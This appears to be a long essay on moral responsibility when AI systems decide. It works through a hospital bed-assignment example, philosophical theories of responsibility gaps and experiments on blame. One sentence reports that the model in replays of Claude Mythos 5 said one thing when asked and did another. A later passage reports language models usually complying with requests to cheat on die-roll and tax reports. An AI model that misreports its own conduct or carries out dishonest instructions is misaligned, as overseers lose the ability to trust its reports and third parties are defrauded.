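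The argument also depends on how specifically someone must have foreseen the harm, which philosophers dispute. A reasonable test is whether a person who foresaw that type of harm would have known what precaution to take. Knowing that old records reflect doctors' habits as well as facts about patients passes this test, because it would have prompted the developer to ask why some results were missing. Knowing only that something may go wrong is usually too vague, though it can be a reason to have somebody watch the program.

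In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne defends the idea of a responsibility gap by insisting on a stricter sense of autonomy. In this sense, an autonomous robot's decisions have no causal link to its makers, so even a perfectly ethical company would have no say in what its robot did. Champagne compares such a robot to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who can decide where to fly.

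But a police force that gave its officers such bullets would obviously be responsible for the consequences. Champagne also admits that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this sense. Matthias's lift does not, since it only adjusts itself to reduce waiting times. With the stricter definition, the argument therefore avoids the objection about foreseeable errors but no longer applies to existing machines.

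### Whether a gap would be bad

Peter Königs grants that there may be responsibility gaps but asks why they would be a problem. One worry is that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. According to Champagne, who quotes and criticises him, Königs replies that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still to blame, however autonomous the machine. A gap can arise only when nobody was at fault in these ways, so careless people cannot use it to escape blame.

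Champagne answers that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. Someone can be indifferent to the number of planets, but not to a sociopath moving in next door. He points out that Matthias could just as easily have called the gap "the responsibility problem".

This shows only that the word "gap" matters less than it seems. If it means that something valuable is missing, then a gap is bad, but the fact that nobody is to blame doesn't show that there is one. Champagne's better argument is that blame deters people from causing harm, so we would lose something valuable if we could no longer blame them. But Königs has already answered this for people who were careless, and nobody needs to deter those who took proper care.

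The answer is less convincing in practice than in principle. A company whose program has killed somebody will say that nobody could have foreseen the death, and outsiders may be unable to prove otherwise. Careless people could then escape blame, even if someone is always responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that we can achieve the aims of blame in other ways. A programmer can stop a system from repeating a mistake without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour the victim. The first point is sound, as long as correcting the system is somebody's job. The second is weaker, because a funeral affirms that the man's life mattered but does not tell his family why he was refused a bed.

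Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism and Responsibility for AI*, also accepts the gap without finding it worrying. He argues that responsibility depends only on factors within the person, not on the consequences of their actions. So nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, though people may still justly face punishment or owe compensation. On this view, a poisoner is also responsible only for what she did to bring about her victim's death, not for the death itself. Since the same gap exists when no machine is involved, it is no special reason to worry about machines.

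### The hospital with a known error rate

Suppose the hospital, before buying the program, asked a panel of doctors to review 600 old cases, about as many as it handles in a winter. The panel concluded that the doctors at the time had given the bed to the wrong patient in 24 cases and that the program would have done so in 12. If three in four such mistakes are fatal, 18 patients would die in a winter from the doctors' mistakes and nine from the program's.

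Management could not have known that this man would be one of the nine. But if each of 600 assignments independently has a 1.5% chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance of a winter without one is 0.985<sup>600</sup>, or about one in 9,000. So management could be almost certain that somebody would die as he did. It also had control, since it could have kept the approval step or declined to buy the program.

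Management is to blame for the man's death if it learned the program's error rate but never looked at the errors, even though the program did better than the doctors. The panel had to identify the program's 12 mistakes to count them, so the hospital had the files. Suppose that four of these files lacked a blood result, and that results were missing in only 30 of the 600 cases. Having a doctor spend ten minutes on each of those 30 would have taken five hours over the whole winter and could have saved about three lives.

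Suppose management did introduce this check, and the man died because of one of the other eight mistakes, for which nobody could find a practical remedy. Then nobody deserves blame, but the managers can still tell his family what they knew, why they used the program anyway and how they tried to reduce its errors. Hospitals are in the same position when a patient dies of a known complication of a necessary operation, so if this is a responsibility gap, it existed in medicine long before computers.

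### The hospital with a failure no test could have shown

The developer could have deleted the result from a few files and watched the scores fall, so the program's rule about missing results is not a failure of this kind. Suppose instead that a new infection reaches the town in January. On the first day, it produces blood results that in every known illness meant the patient would recover on an ordinary ward. No old record includes the infection, and no tester would have thought of it. The program gives the man a low score, and he dies.

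The developer has a complete excuse. Management knew only that something unexpected might happen, which gave it no reason to look for this infection in particular. But an approval step is useful because it lets a doctor catch errors that nobody predicted. If a doctor with enough time would have seen that the man was dying, whatever his blood results, the managers who dropped the step must answer for his death. They may deserve less blame than managers who ignored a known pattern of errors, but the fact that no test could have revealed the problem does not excuse them.

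If any doctor would also have misjudged the infection, nobody is to blame for the first death, just as nobody would have been if doctors had assigned the beds. But regular reviews of deaths among patients with low scores would soon reveal that something was wrong, so a hospital that doesn't hold them is to blame for failing to notice as more patients die.

So a gap in culpability remains only for harm that occurs before reasonable precautions could have revealed the problem. Software can widen this gap. If 40 hospitals use the same program and each admits one patient with the new infection in the first week, the program will get all 40 cases wrong before the first weekly review. Forty doctors deciding separately might have made different guesses, and some would probably have been right. But a company knows how many hospitals use its program and can foresee that they will share its errors,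 so it should check sooner when more hospitals use it.

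## Who should answer for what a machine decides

The hospital's managers could have had a doctor check the few files with missing blood results, so the man's death leaves no gap in culpability. But his family might also want answers from the company that sold the program, the officials who approved it, or the doctor who glanced at the list. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for deciding who should answer for the death, and one proposal includes the program itself among the candidates.

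| Where responsibility lies | Who answers for the man's death | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| With those who delegate | The managers, the company and any officials who approved the program | They put the program in a person's place |
| With the human partner of the machine | The doctor, or the company if it monitors and updates the program | They supervise it |
| With those who use the machine as an instrument | The managers and the company | They owed other people care in choosing and preparing it |
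| With the whole network | Everyone who contributed | They helped to cause the death or could have prevented it |
| With a volunteer | Whoever agreed beforehand to answer | They consented |
| With the machine | The program | People can usefully treat it as responsible |

### The people who delegate

Porter argues that people who deploy an autonomous system are delegating to it. She takes a contrast from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Someone who cooks with pans and an oven is using tools, but someone who has another person cook for her has put that person in her place. A program that assigns beds likewise takes the place of someone who would otherwise have to judge. It is a proxy, and the people who delegate to it are its principals. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

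1. Anyone who delegates a task sets it in motion, puts a proxy in the place of a person and authorises the proxy to act.
2. Someone who does this is as open to moral appraisal for the results as if they had acted personally.
3. The users, regulators and developers of an autonomous system delegate to it together.
4. Therefore, they are all open to moral appraisal for the harm it does, including harm they could not foresee or control at the time.

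Setting something in motion does not by itself make someone responsible for the result, so the organiser of a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But a principal who has authorised a substitute cannot use the loss of control as an excuse, because giving up control is part of delegating. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, for example, no longer chooses the room. This goes further than Aristotle, who traced a drunken offender's responsibility back to the fault of drinking, because Porter's principals may have done nothing wrong when they delegated.

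Dozens of people can be involved at each level, so Porter traces responsibility to those who make the final decision at that level. She suggests requiring them to identify themselves and record their reasons. In the hospital case, they would be the managers who made automatic assignment the policy, whoever at the company declared the program ready, and any regulator who approved it. The doctor is not a principal, because she delegated nothing. She may still be to blame for not reading the list, but the family's questions about the program should go to other people. This is an advantage of the theory, since organisations find it easy to blame whoever was nearest.

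Porter answers the objection that this blames people for what they could not prevent by distinguishing appraisal from blame. People who are open to appraisal have to justify their decisions, but they are not necessarily to blame. Principals deserve blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral questions such as who bears the risk and who benefits, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. In one of her examples, Jacinta is going to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs out from behind parked cars. Striped shadows delay the car's sensors, and the car hits the child. Jacinta may be blameless if she chose the car to reduce pollution or because it is safer. If she was on a vanity trip in a new toy, Porter thinks she is to blame, even if she was not negligent.

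The test of purpose is too harsh. Suppose Jacinta would hit a pedestrian once in ten million trips and the car would do so once in fifty million. If she has to make the trip anyway, taking the car for fun makes the street safer than driving herself, yet under Porter's test she seems to be to blame for the accident. Similarly, managers who bought the hospital's program only to save money would, under the test, be to blame for all nine deaths it causes in a winter, although the doctors' mistakes would have caused 18. A selfish motive reflects badly on the managers, but it gives the man's family no more reason to complain about the risk than they would have if the managers had made the same choice, with the same care, out of kindness.

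Treating the principals as if they had acted personally also goes too far. The managers should have to justify letting a program decide without studying its mistakes. None of them personally refused a dying man a bed because of a blank in his file, which would have been absurdly careless.

Refusing to delegate needs a justification too. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) insists that the moral burden of killing must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But he adds that a commander may also have "dirty hands" if he knowingly keeps a less discriminating human process when a more precise and carefully constrained AI system is available. By the same reasoning, the hospital's managers would have had to answer for nine more deaths if they had kept the doctors in charge despite the panel's figures.

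*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) also places responsibility on those who design AI and delegate to it. Radanliev reaches this view by comparing AI with the artificial beings of myth and history. Talos, the mechanical guardian in Greek myth, had a limited task and a single weak point. The Golem of Jewish folklore was a protector that obeyed conditionally and that humans could override. In each case Radanliev asks what authority people had delegated, how they could interrupt it and how it failed. These questions apply to the hospital, where people could interrupt the system but nobody had time to.

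However, Radanliev defines moral agency as requiring intention, an understanding of norms and accountability, and then says artificial systems lack it. Readers who think a future machine could meet those conditions will want an argument that it could not. Placing responsibility with "human actors and institutions" also leaves the family with a long list of people to ask, though Porter's three levels at least shorten it.

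### Working with a machine or using one

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that humans and AI systems act together, so we should ask who is responsible in a collaboration. According to *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020), Nyholm thinks current AI has *supervised agency*, which means it pursues a goal within certain rules under the watch of an authority that can stop it or take over. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising. In the same way, a person who supervises a self-driving car is responsible for how it drives. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it, the manufacturer is responsible.

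At the hospital, this points first to the doctor, who could see the list and overrule it. Holding her responsible would be unfair, because she had nineteen other patients and no information about the man except what was on the list or at his bedside. Supervision justifies holding someone responsible only if that person is able to supervise. *The retribution-gap and responsibility-loci related to robots* raises another difficulty for Nyholm, which is that many people may be involved without obviously collaborating. The developer and the doctor, for instance, have never met and were not trying to do anything together.

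Köhler accepts that AI systems have supervised agency but denies that it amounts to acting together. He relies mainly on Michael Bratman's account of shared intention. On this account, for Anna and Ben to take a walk together, each must intend that *they* walk, and that they do so because of both intentions and through plans that fit together. All this must also be common knowledge between them. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not meet these conditions. Neither do a passenger and a self-driving car. The car can intend to reach an address, and the passenger can intend to use the car to get there, without either intending that they drive there together. Putting one party in command does not turn this into acting together, because people who act together under a commander still need a shared intention.

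Some AI agents come closer to Bratman's conditions than a car does. An agent helping a doctor find a bed can tell her which wards it has tried and change its plan when she changes hers. Köhler leaves open whether a machine could ever have a shared intention, but we would not learn much about responsibility by settling this. The adult in the bank is responsible whether the child is a partner or a tool, because the adult understands what they are doing and started it.

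Köhler proposes instead that people are responsible for AI in the way they are responsible for animals they use as instruments. Whoever trains an attack dog must train it properly, check the results and warn the buyer about the risks. The handler must keep the dog away from bystanders and not use it where the danger is too great. If a dog and an unpredictable device each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, it makes no moral difference which one someone uses. Designers have more control over a program than trainers have over a dog, so Köhler thinks their duties are stricter. He would call it reckless to send an armed robot into combat if nobody can predict how it will carry out its task. But if the risk was low and everybody took proper care, he says any harm is an accident for which nobody is responsible.

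On this view, the company is like the dogs' trainer and should have found out how the program treats a blank. The hospital's managers are like a police force that chooses which dogs to use and how. If the force gave one handler nineteen dogs, it could hardly blame her when one of them bit somebody, and the managers could hardly blame the doctor for much the same reason.

The comparison helps less in deciding how much care is enough. People have trained dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what can go wrong, whereas Köhler leaves the specific duties of AI developers to further research. If the company said that it had tested the program on 600 files, and the family replied that it should have tested what happens when a result is missing, calling the program an "instrument" would not settle who was right.

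Porter thinks calling a system a tool cannot explain why its makers and users *deserve* responsibility for harm they did not foresee. But apart from her test of purpose, she disagrees with Köhler less than it seems. Suppose everybody took proper care, considered who would bear the risk and had a purpose that justified it. Köhler would say nobody is responsible for the death, while Porter would say the principals are responsible but not to blame. On either view, the family could reasonably ask the managers why they used the program, and the managers could give a good answer.

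### Everyone in the network

Some harms result from many actions that are harmless individually. Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016 that everyone who contributed causally to such a harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, though there can be grounds for releasing someone. At the hospital, those responsible would include the technician whose result was late and the doctors who, years earlier, had skipped the test for patients who looked well.

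Later writers keep the network but change how much responsibility each member bears. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, divides responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy a system, its users and its regulators, according to how far each could anticipate the risk and intervene. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, take a similar view of healthcare. They point out that a robot cannot act unless people deploy and maintain it, and that those people's work depends on the robot. Although the dependence is mutual, only the managers can end it, by switching the robot off.

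Karpova herself asks whether responsibility can keep its moral weight when it is so diffuse. It can after a harm has happened, since several people can each be fully to blame. Sharing responsibility for preventing the harm is more dangerous. Suppose a doctor who knows it is her job to check missing results does so 95% of the time. If five people share the job instead, each might check only 20% of the time, assuming that one of the others is doing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody checks is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three, compared with one in 20 when the job was hers alone.

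Floridi's version gives everyone a reason to care about the result, since each person bears the whole responsibility. But the technician could not have known that a program two floors away would treat a late result as a favorable one. Making her answer for the death would be unfair and would teach her only to hurry. Karpova avoids this by matching responsibility to what people could do. The developer and the managers could do the most, so in this case her network assigns most of the responsibility to the same people Porter would have named.

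The network is most useful for finding causes. Looking only at the managers' decision would not have revealed that the trouble began years earlier with doctors' habits. So an investigation should trace the whole network, but it can do that without holding everyone in it responsible.

### Taking responsibility in advance

If it is unclear who should answer for a machine's decision, someone could volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for what happens in a war, but think he overlooked a way to ensure this. Their solution is "blank check" responsibility. Before an army uses autonomous weapons, a high-ranking military or political figure publicly accepts responsibility for whatever the weapons do, even if this agreement is that person's only connection to the result.

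Champagne and Tonkens compare the connection between the volunteer and the weapon's actions to the one between the word "chair" and chairs, which exists only because people agree on it. They concede that assigning blame in this way is usually called scapegoating, but they think it is fair here because the volunteer gives informed consent and receives the prestige of the office in exchange. They argue that somebody should sign for such weapons if an army uses them, but they do not recommend using them.

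The hospital's medical director could sign something similar before the winter. The family would then know at once whom to ask. A director who might lose her post over a mistake by the program would also have a strong reason to read about its mistakes before signing.

Only some kinds of responsibility can be created by choice. A director who promises to investigate every death, meet the families and pay for the damage then has a duty to do so. But agreeing to take the blame for someone else's act cannot make a person guilty of it. Suppose a woman signs a paper accepting punishment for whatever her brother does, and he murders someone. A court that imprisoned her would be punishing an innocent person, even though her signature would weaken her grounds for complaint.

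Champagne's later article, *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, gives an argument that supports this conclusion. It describes a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. When they ask about a secret briefcase, he says truthfully that he knows nothing about it, which is also what a spy would say. Even if a billion people blame him, he will not know where the briefcase is. So being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. Champagne uses the story against those who would hold robots responsible, but the same reasoning implies that a general's signature does not make the general guilty.

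Champagne also describes the person who must suffer under the blank check as someone who switched on a violent robot. That person has done something dangerous, so we might blame them whether or not they had signed. The agreement matters mainly when the volunteer has done nothing wrong, which is when punishment is hardest to justify.

Maximilian Kiener has made a more modest proposal for AI in general. He rejects accepting blame and punishment in advance, but thinks people can become *answerable* for harm an AI system causes by declaring, before or after it happens, that they are. This is easier to accept, because a person can owe an explanation or an apology without being guilty. Doctors already do something like it. Tigard (2021) notes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that attending practitioners should often take the blame for medical errors, and even for unavoidable harm.

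If the night doctor told the family that she was in charge and was sorry, it might well comfort them. They might also go home believing that a tired doctor had caused the death and never hear about the approval step. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility can hide the people who ought to answer, so the volunteer should have power over the decision. Champagne and Tonkens are right to ask that the volunteer hold a high rank, since a junior employee who has to sign to keep her job has hardly consented.

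### The machine itself

Tigard does not think machines are moral agents in the full sense, but he treats how we can *hold* them responsible as a separate question. People adapt their practices of blame and sanction to many targets, including companies, and he thinks some of these practices could extend to AI systems. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to one another, and he expects sanctions to be less effective against a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

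The hospital could record the death as the program's error, withdraw its authority to assign beds and retrain it on better records. These steps would be sensible, but the hospital's staff would carry them out, and the program would take no part in correcting its own faults.

Champagne objects that robots have no "skin in the game" because they have nothing vital to lose. Comparing them with companies does not help, because a fine affects a company by hurting people who would otherwise have had the money, as Champagne and Tonkens point out. This is a good objection to *punishing* the program, but not to changing it to prevent another death, which would be worth doing whether or not the program minded.

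Champagne also argues that people care whether an agent is *really* responsible. He cites a woman in Quebec who had worked as a nurse for 20 years when health officials discovered that she was an impostor. The officials dismissed her even though nobody could show that she had been incompetent. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the president of the nurses' order worried that her actions could have had serious consequences for patients, which is a practical concern about risk. If people mainly want evidence of competence, a machine might be able to provide it.

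A better objection is that a robot can carry out a task on one principle and report another, which is a serious obstacle to answerability. Champagne quotes roboticists who found that the parts of a system that make people trust its explanations need not be the parts that make it perform well. In the replays of Claude Mythos 5, what the model said when asked similarly differed from what it did.

The hospital's program also cannot make amends. It owns nothing it could use to compensate the family, and if a language model wrote them an apology, they would reasonably want to know who had asked it to. Holding the machine responsible therefore makes sense as a way of correcting it, but it would be an evasion as an answer to the family, because the managers could announce that they had suspended the program without explaining why they had trusted it.

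### Keeping somebody in control

All these proposals start from a machine that is already in use. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead asked in 2018 how to design and organise a system so that a responsible person remains in place. They took the phrase *meaningful human control* from the debate about autonomous weapons and, building on Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, gave it two conditions:

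1. *Tracking*: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for it.

Porter traces a machine's decision to the people who delegated it, whatever they knew. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing also requires somebody who understood the machine they were delegating to.

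The hospital failed both conditions. Its doctors would have wanted a missing result to prompt a question, but the program treated it as a sign of health. And nobody understood the program well enough, since the developer had not noticed its rule about missing results, the managers had not studied its errors and the doctor knew only its scores.

A program can meet both conditions without a human approving every case. For example, it could assign beds automatically if it sent files with missing results to a doctor and a suitable person understood its limits. Even with human approval of every output, a program could fail to meet them if the person approving has 28.8 seconds per case and sees only the score. Karpova considers meaningful human control central to preventing harm and to settling responsibility afterwards, and requires humans to remain "sufficiently involved". Conditions like these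 are needed to make "sufficiently" precise.

Tracking also requires someone to decide first whose reasons count. Managers may want short stays, doctors may want to help the sickest patients first, and a company may want few complaints. A program could follow the managers' wishes perfectly and still treat patients badly. Deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral theory, or at least an agreement among the people affected. Tracking is also hard to verify in AI agents, because a system that responds to the right reasons in a test may respond to something else during a long task.

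Tracing has a different weakness. An employee who was trained to understand a system and told that she is responsible for it would meet the condition, but she would still be a moral crumple zone if her organisation gave her no power to change the system.

To avoid this, the person who accepts responsibility in advance should also be able to restore the approval step, hire a second night doctor and switch the program off. At the hospital, that is probably the medical director. She would need to know how often the program is wrong, which patients it tends to misjudge and what her staff can do about them, but she would not have to understand every number in it. Before the winter began, she could have learned most of this from the panel's review of 600 old cases.

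## How people assign blame when machines decide

The medical director may be the right person to answer for the man's death, but his family might blame the doctor, the program or nobody at all. Psychologists study such reactions by telling volunteers about a harm and asking how much blame each party deserves. These experiments measure how people judge but don't establish who is responsible. Still, people's judgements influence whom families sue and which companies come under pressure to change.

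### The same choice by a person and a machine

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 undergraduates the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Each student read about a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted the trolley or did not, then rated that agent's conduct on 100-point scales. The AI averaged 44 for blame and the worker 32, whichever choice they had made. But the students did not rate the AI's conduct as significantly more wrong or less permissible. The type of agent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in blame, so it is a weak predictor of any particular student's reaction.

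In a second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge dilemma, in which saving the five means pushing someone to their death. They assigned 53 points of blame for pushing and 38 for refusing, with no difference between the human and the AI. Zhang and colleagues speculate that pushing provokes such strong emotion that people attend to the act rather than to who did it. In a third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. They still rated the AI's conduct in the trolley case as less permissible than the human's, but the gap in blame shrank from 12 points to about four, too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's evidence that people blame AI more therefore comes from a single experiment with students.

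Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found a clearer preference for humans, though they measured how acceptable participants found the decision-maker and how they felt about the decision, not blame. In their first experiment, 254 Chinese adults read about a car that would hit two pedestrians unless it swerved and hit one. Participants rated acceptability on a five-point scale, and the human driver averaged 3.5 and the autonomous driving system 2.7.

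In their second experiment, with 269 people, swerving sent the car off a cliff and killed the driver. When the car swerved, participants felt more contempt, anger and disgust towards the system than towards the human driver. When it stayed on course and killed the two pedestrians, they felt less contempt and anger towards the system. However, the two did not really make the same choice, because the human who swerved gave up his own life and the system gave up somebody else's. People would also react differently to a bodyguard who jumps in front of a bullet and one who pushes a colleague in front of it, even though both are human.

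Older findings conflict too. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bertram Malle and others in which people blamed a human much more for diverting the trolley than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it. They also cite a later study in which judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot.

One reason for the conflict is that researchers ask different questions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments, each with 200 people, on eight kinds of responsibility for bail decisions. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned the humans more responsibility of the kinds that concern the present and the future, a difference that questions about blame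 alone would have missed.

Blame also depends on the details of the scenario. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a 2023 study of algorithmic harm, participants blamed a medical AI system more if its decision led to a patient's death, but the effect was small, and it made no difference whether the system could explain its decision. They blamed the developer more if the system discriminated, whereas their judgements of the user depended more on how much harm the system did. Two experiments on blame for AI can therefore get different results because one describes an unfair decision and the other a fatal one.

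*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Malle's Path Model of Blame, in which people judging an unintended harm consider who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have prevented it. Most experimental stories give little information about what the AI could do, so readers have to guess. Someone who imagines a nearly infallible machine will probably blame it more than someone who imagines a simple timer attached to a switch.

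### When both drivers make a mistake

Machines rarely act without a human nearby. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of a study published in 2020, examined cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while the second watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. The researchers described two kinds of fatal accident to each of 786 Americans recruited online. In one, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second driver steps in and swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver fails to avoid a pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in.

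When only the second driver made a mistake, people blamed a human and a machine about equally, at 87 and 84 points out of 100. When both drivers made mistakes, the ratings, which combine blame with causal responsibility, were as follows:

| Main driver and second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
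| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was the main driver. But a human who shared a car with a machine received about as much blame as one who shared it with another human. The gap arose mainly because people blamed a machine less when there was a human in the car. A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. A fully autonomous car scored 76 for blame, compared with 60 and 49 for machines that shared control.

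Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the gap. Awad and colleagues do not identify the cause. In the second study, some participants rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car, and the researchers combined the two sets of ratings. If people had blamed the machine less because they thought a machine could not really be at fault, they would probably have blamed the company more.

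A third study, with 973 people, found no difference between human and machine drivers in dilemmas where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The earlier result may depend on whether someone has clearly made a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers *more* than human ones in every situation tested.

### The moral crumple zone

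*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when a machine fails in a way the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. But a clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen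 not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage singled out their mistakes from a long series that included the design of the control room and the managers' decisions. Her account of this accident is convincing, but she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed in this way. Awad's experiments do not test the idea directly either, because the human drivers in them could have prevented the death. A closer test would vary how much the human could do to prevent the death.

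*Don't blame me*, a 2026 experiment on human oversight, varied how much control people had. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, but an AI system limited some participants to four, two or one. Participants with a single option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than others did, even though they had almost no control. However, they were judging events they had taken part in, and an outsider might judge differently.

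*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team's decision turned out badly, people held a human member more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This goes further than Awad's result, in which the human received about the same blame with either partner. The proposed explanation is that people see the human as the more autonomous member, which would make sense if they think of the AI as a tool. But an operator who has 28.8 seconds to approve each case has little autonomy in practice, even if she seems more autonomous than the AI.

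Blame can also move to people who were never in charge of the system. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and staged a fake kidnapping, and her husband believed them without checking. Participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

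When the AI was taken off the list, its share of the blame often went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on the method of calculation. The range is wide partly because it is unclear what should count as a shift. Suppose a juror first gives 30% to the AI, 40% to the company, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 14%, although she thinks no worse of the victim. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the blame a second time with the AI still included, so some people may just have changed their minds. It does show that removing the AI does not reliably shift its share of the blame to the company behind it.

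According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the clinician closest to the patient can become a "liability sink", partly because she is the easiest person to sue. The paper recommends checking whether her role required too much of her or gave her conflicting duties. The doctor in the hospital case had both problems.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also make it easier for people to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people one cent for each point they reported over ten rolls of a die. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes. The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways.

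| Who or what reported the rolls | What someone had to do to cheat | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Write a false rule, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose a set of examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

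In a second study of 801 people, 205 had to report the rolls themselves, and the rest could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with a choice delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie. Turning a dial towards profit also earns the extra cents, but the person has only asked for money and the machine works out which numbers to falsify. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because people can go on seeing themselves as honest and can deny to others that they asked for anything improper.

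The denial is weak. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. A person who chose the dishonest examples could therefore foresee the result, which is what the knowledge condition requires. The hospital's managers would be in a similar position if they had asked for a program that "keeps beds free" and it had learned to turn away patients who needed long stays. They would not have asked for that, but they could have foreseen it, because it is an obvious way to keep beds free.

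The 15% figure is hard to interpret because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest. Someone who chose a setting at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, so the true rate of deliberate cheating may be lower than the table suggests. The stakes were also only 25 cents, and nobody in the study had to face a victim.

Vague instructions seem to encourage people to cheat more than the machine itself does. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked it of machines no more often than of humans. In a version about tax, people intended a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human 85%. But human agents often refused to cheat, even though they lost money by refusing, while the language models in the study, since replaced by newer ones, usually complied. So even if people's requests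 to machines are no more dishonest than their requests to humans, machines will carry out more of the dishonest ones.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In that game, people who want to protect their own money also have a reason to cooperate, whereas in the die-rolling task they could earn more only by lying. People also delegated selfishly long before they could delegate to machines. The same study describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to choose someone to share out money for them tended to pick those who gave the least away.

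### Seeing a machine as a moral agent

How much people blame a machine may depend on what they think it is. *Blaming Humans and Machines* found that how much people blamed an AI system depended more on how they perceived it than on the harm it had done. Psychologists use the term "perceived moral agency" for how much people think something can act by itself and tell right from wrong. Because it depends on what observers believe, a machine can have a great deal of it without meeting any of Himma's conditions.

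In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, nearly all students under 24. The respondents imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for advice on dilemmas about topics such as abortion or sexual consent. They then rated how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent such chatbots were, how independently they acted, and how well they could judge right and wrong.

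Respondents who saw chatbots as more independent also tended to see them as more morally capable. With the other ratings held constant, respondents who rated independence one standard deviation higher rated morality 0.28 standard deviations higher on average, a small effect. Seeming humanlike or lively was linked to perceived morality only through perceived independence. Likeability and intelligence were not linked to perceived independence, but each had a direct link of about 0.2 to perceived morality. Some users may therefore trust a chatbot's moral advice partly because the chatbot is pleasant.

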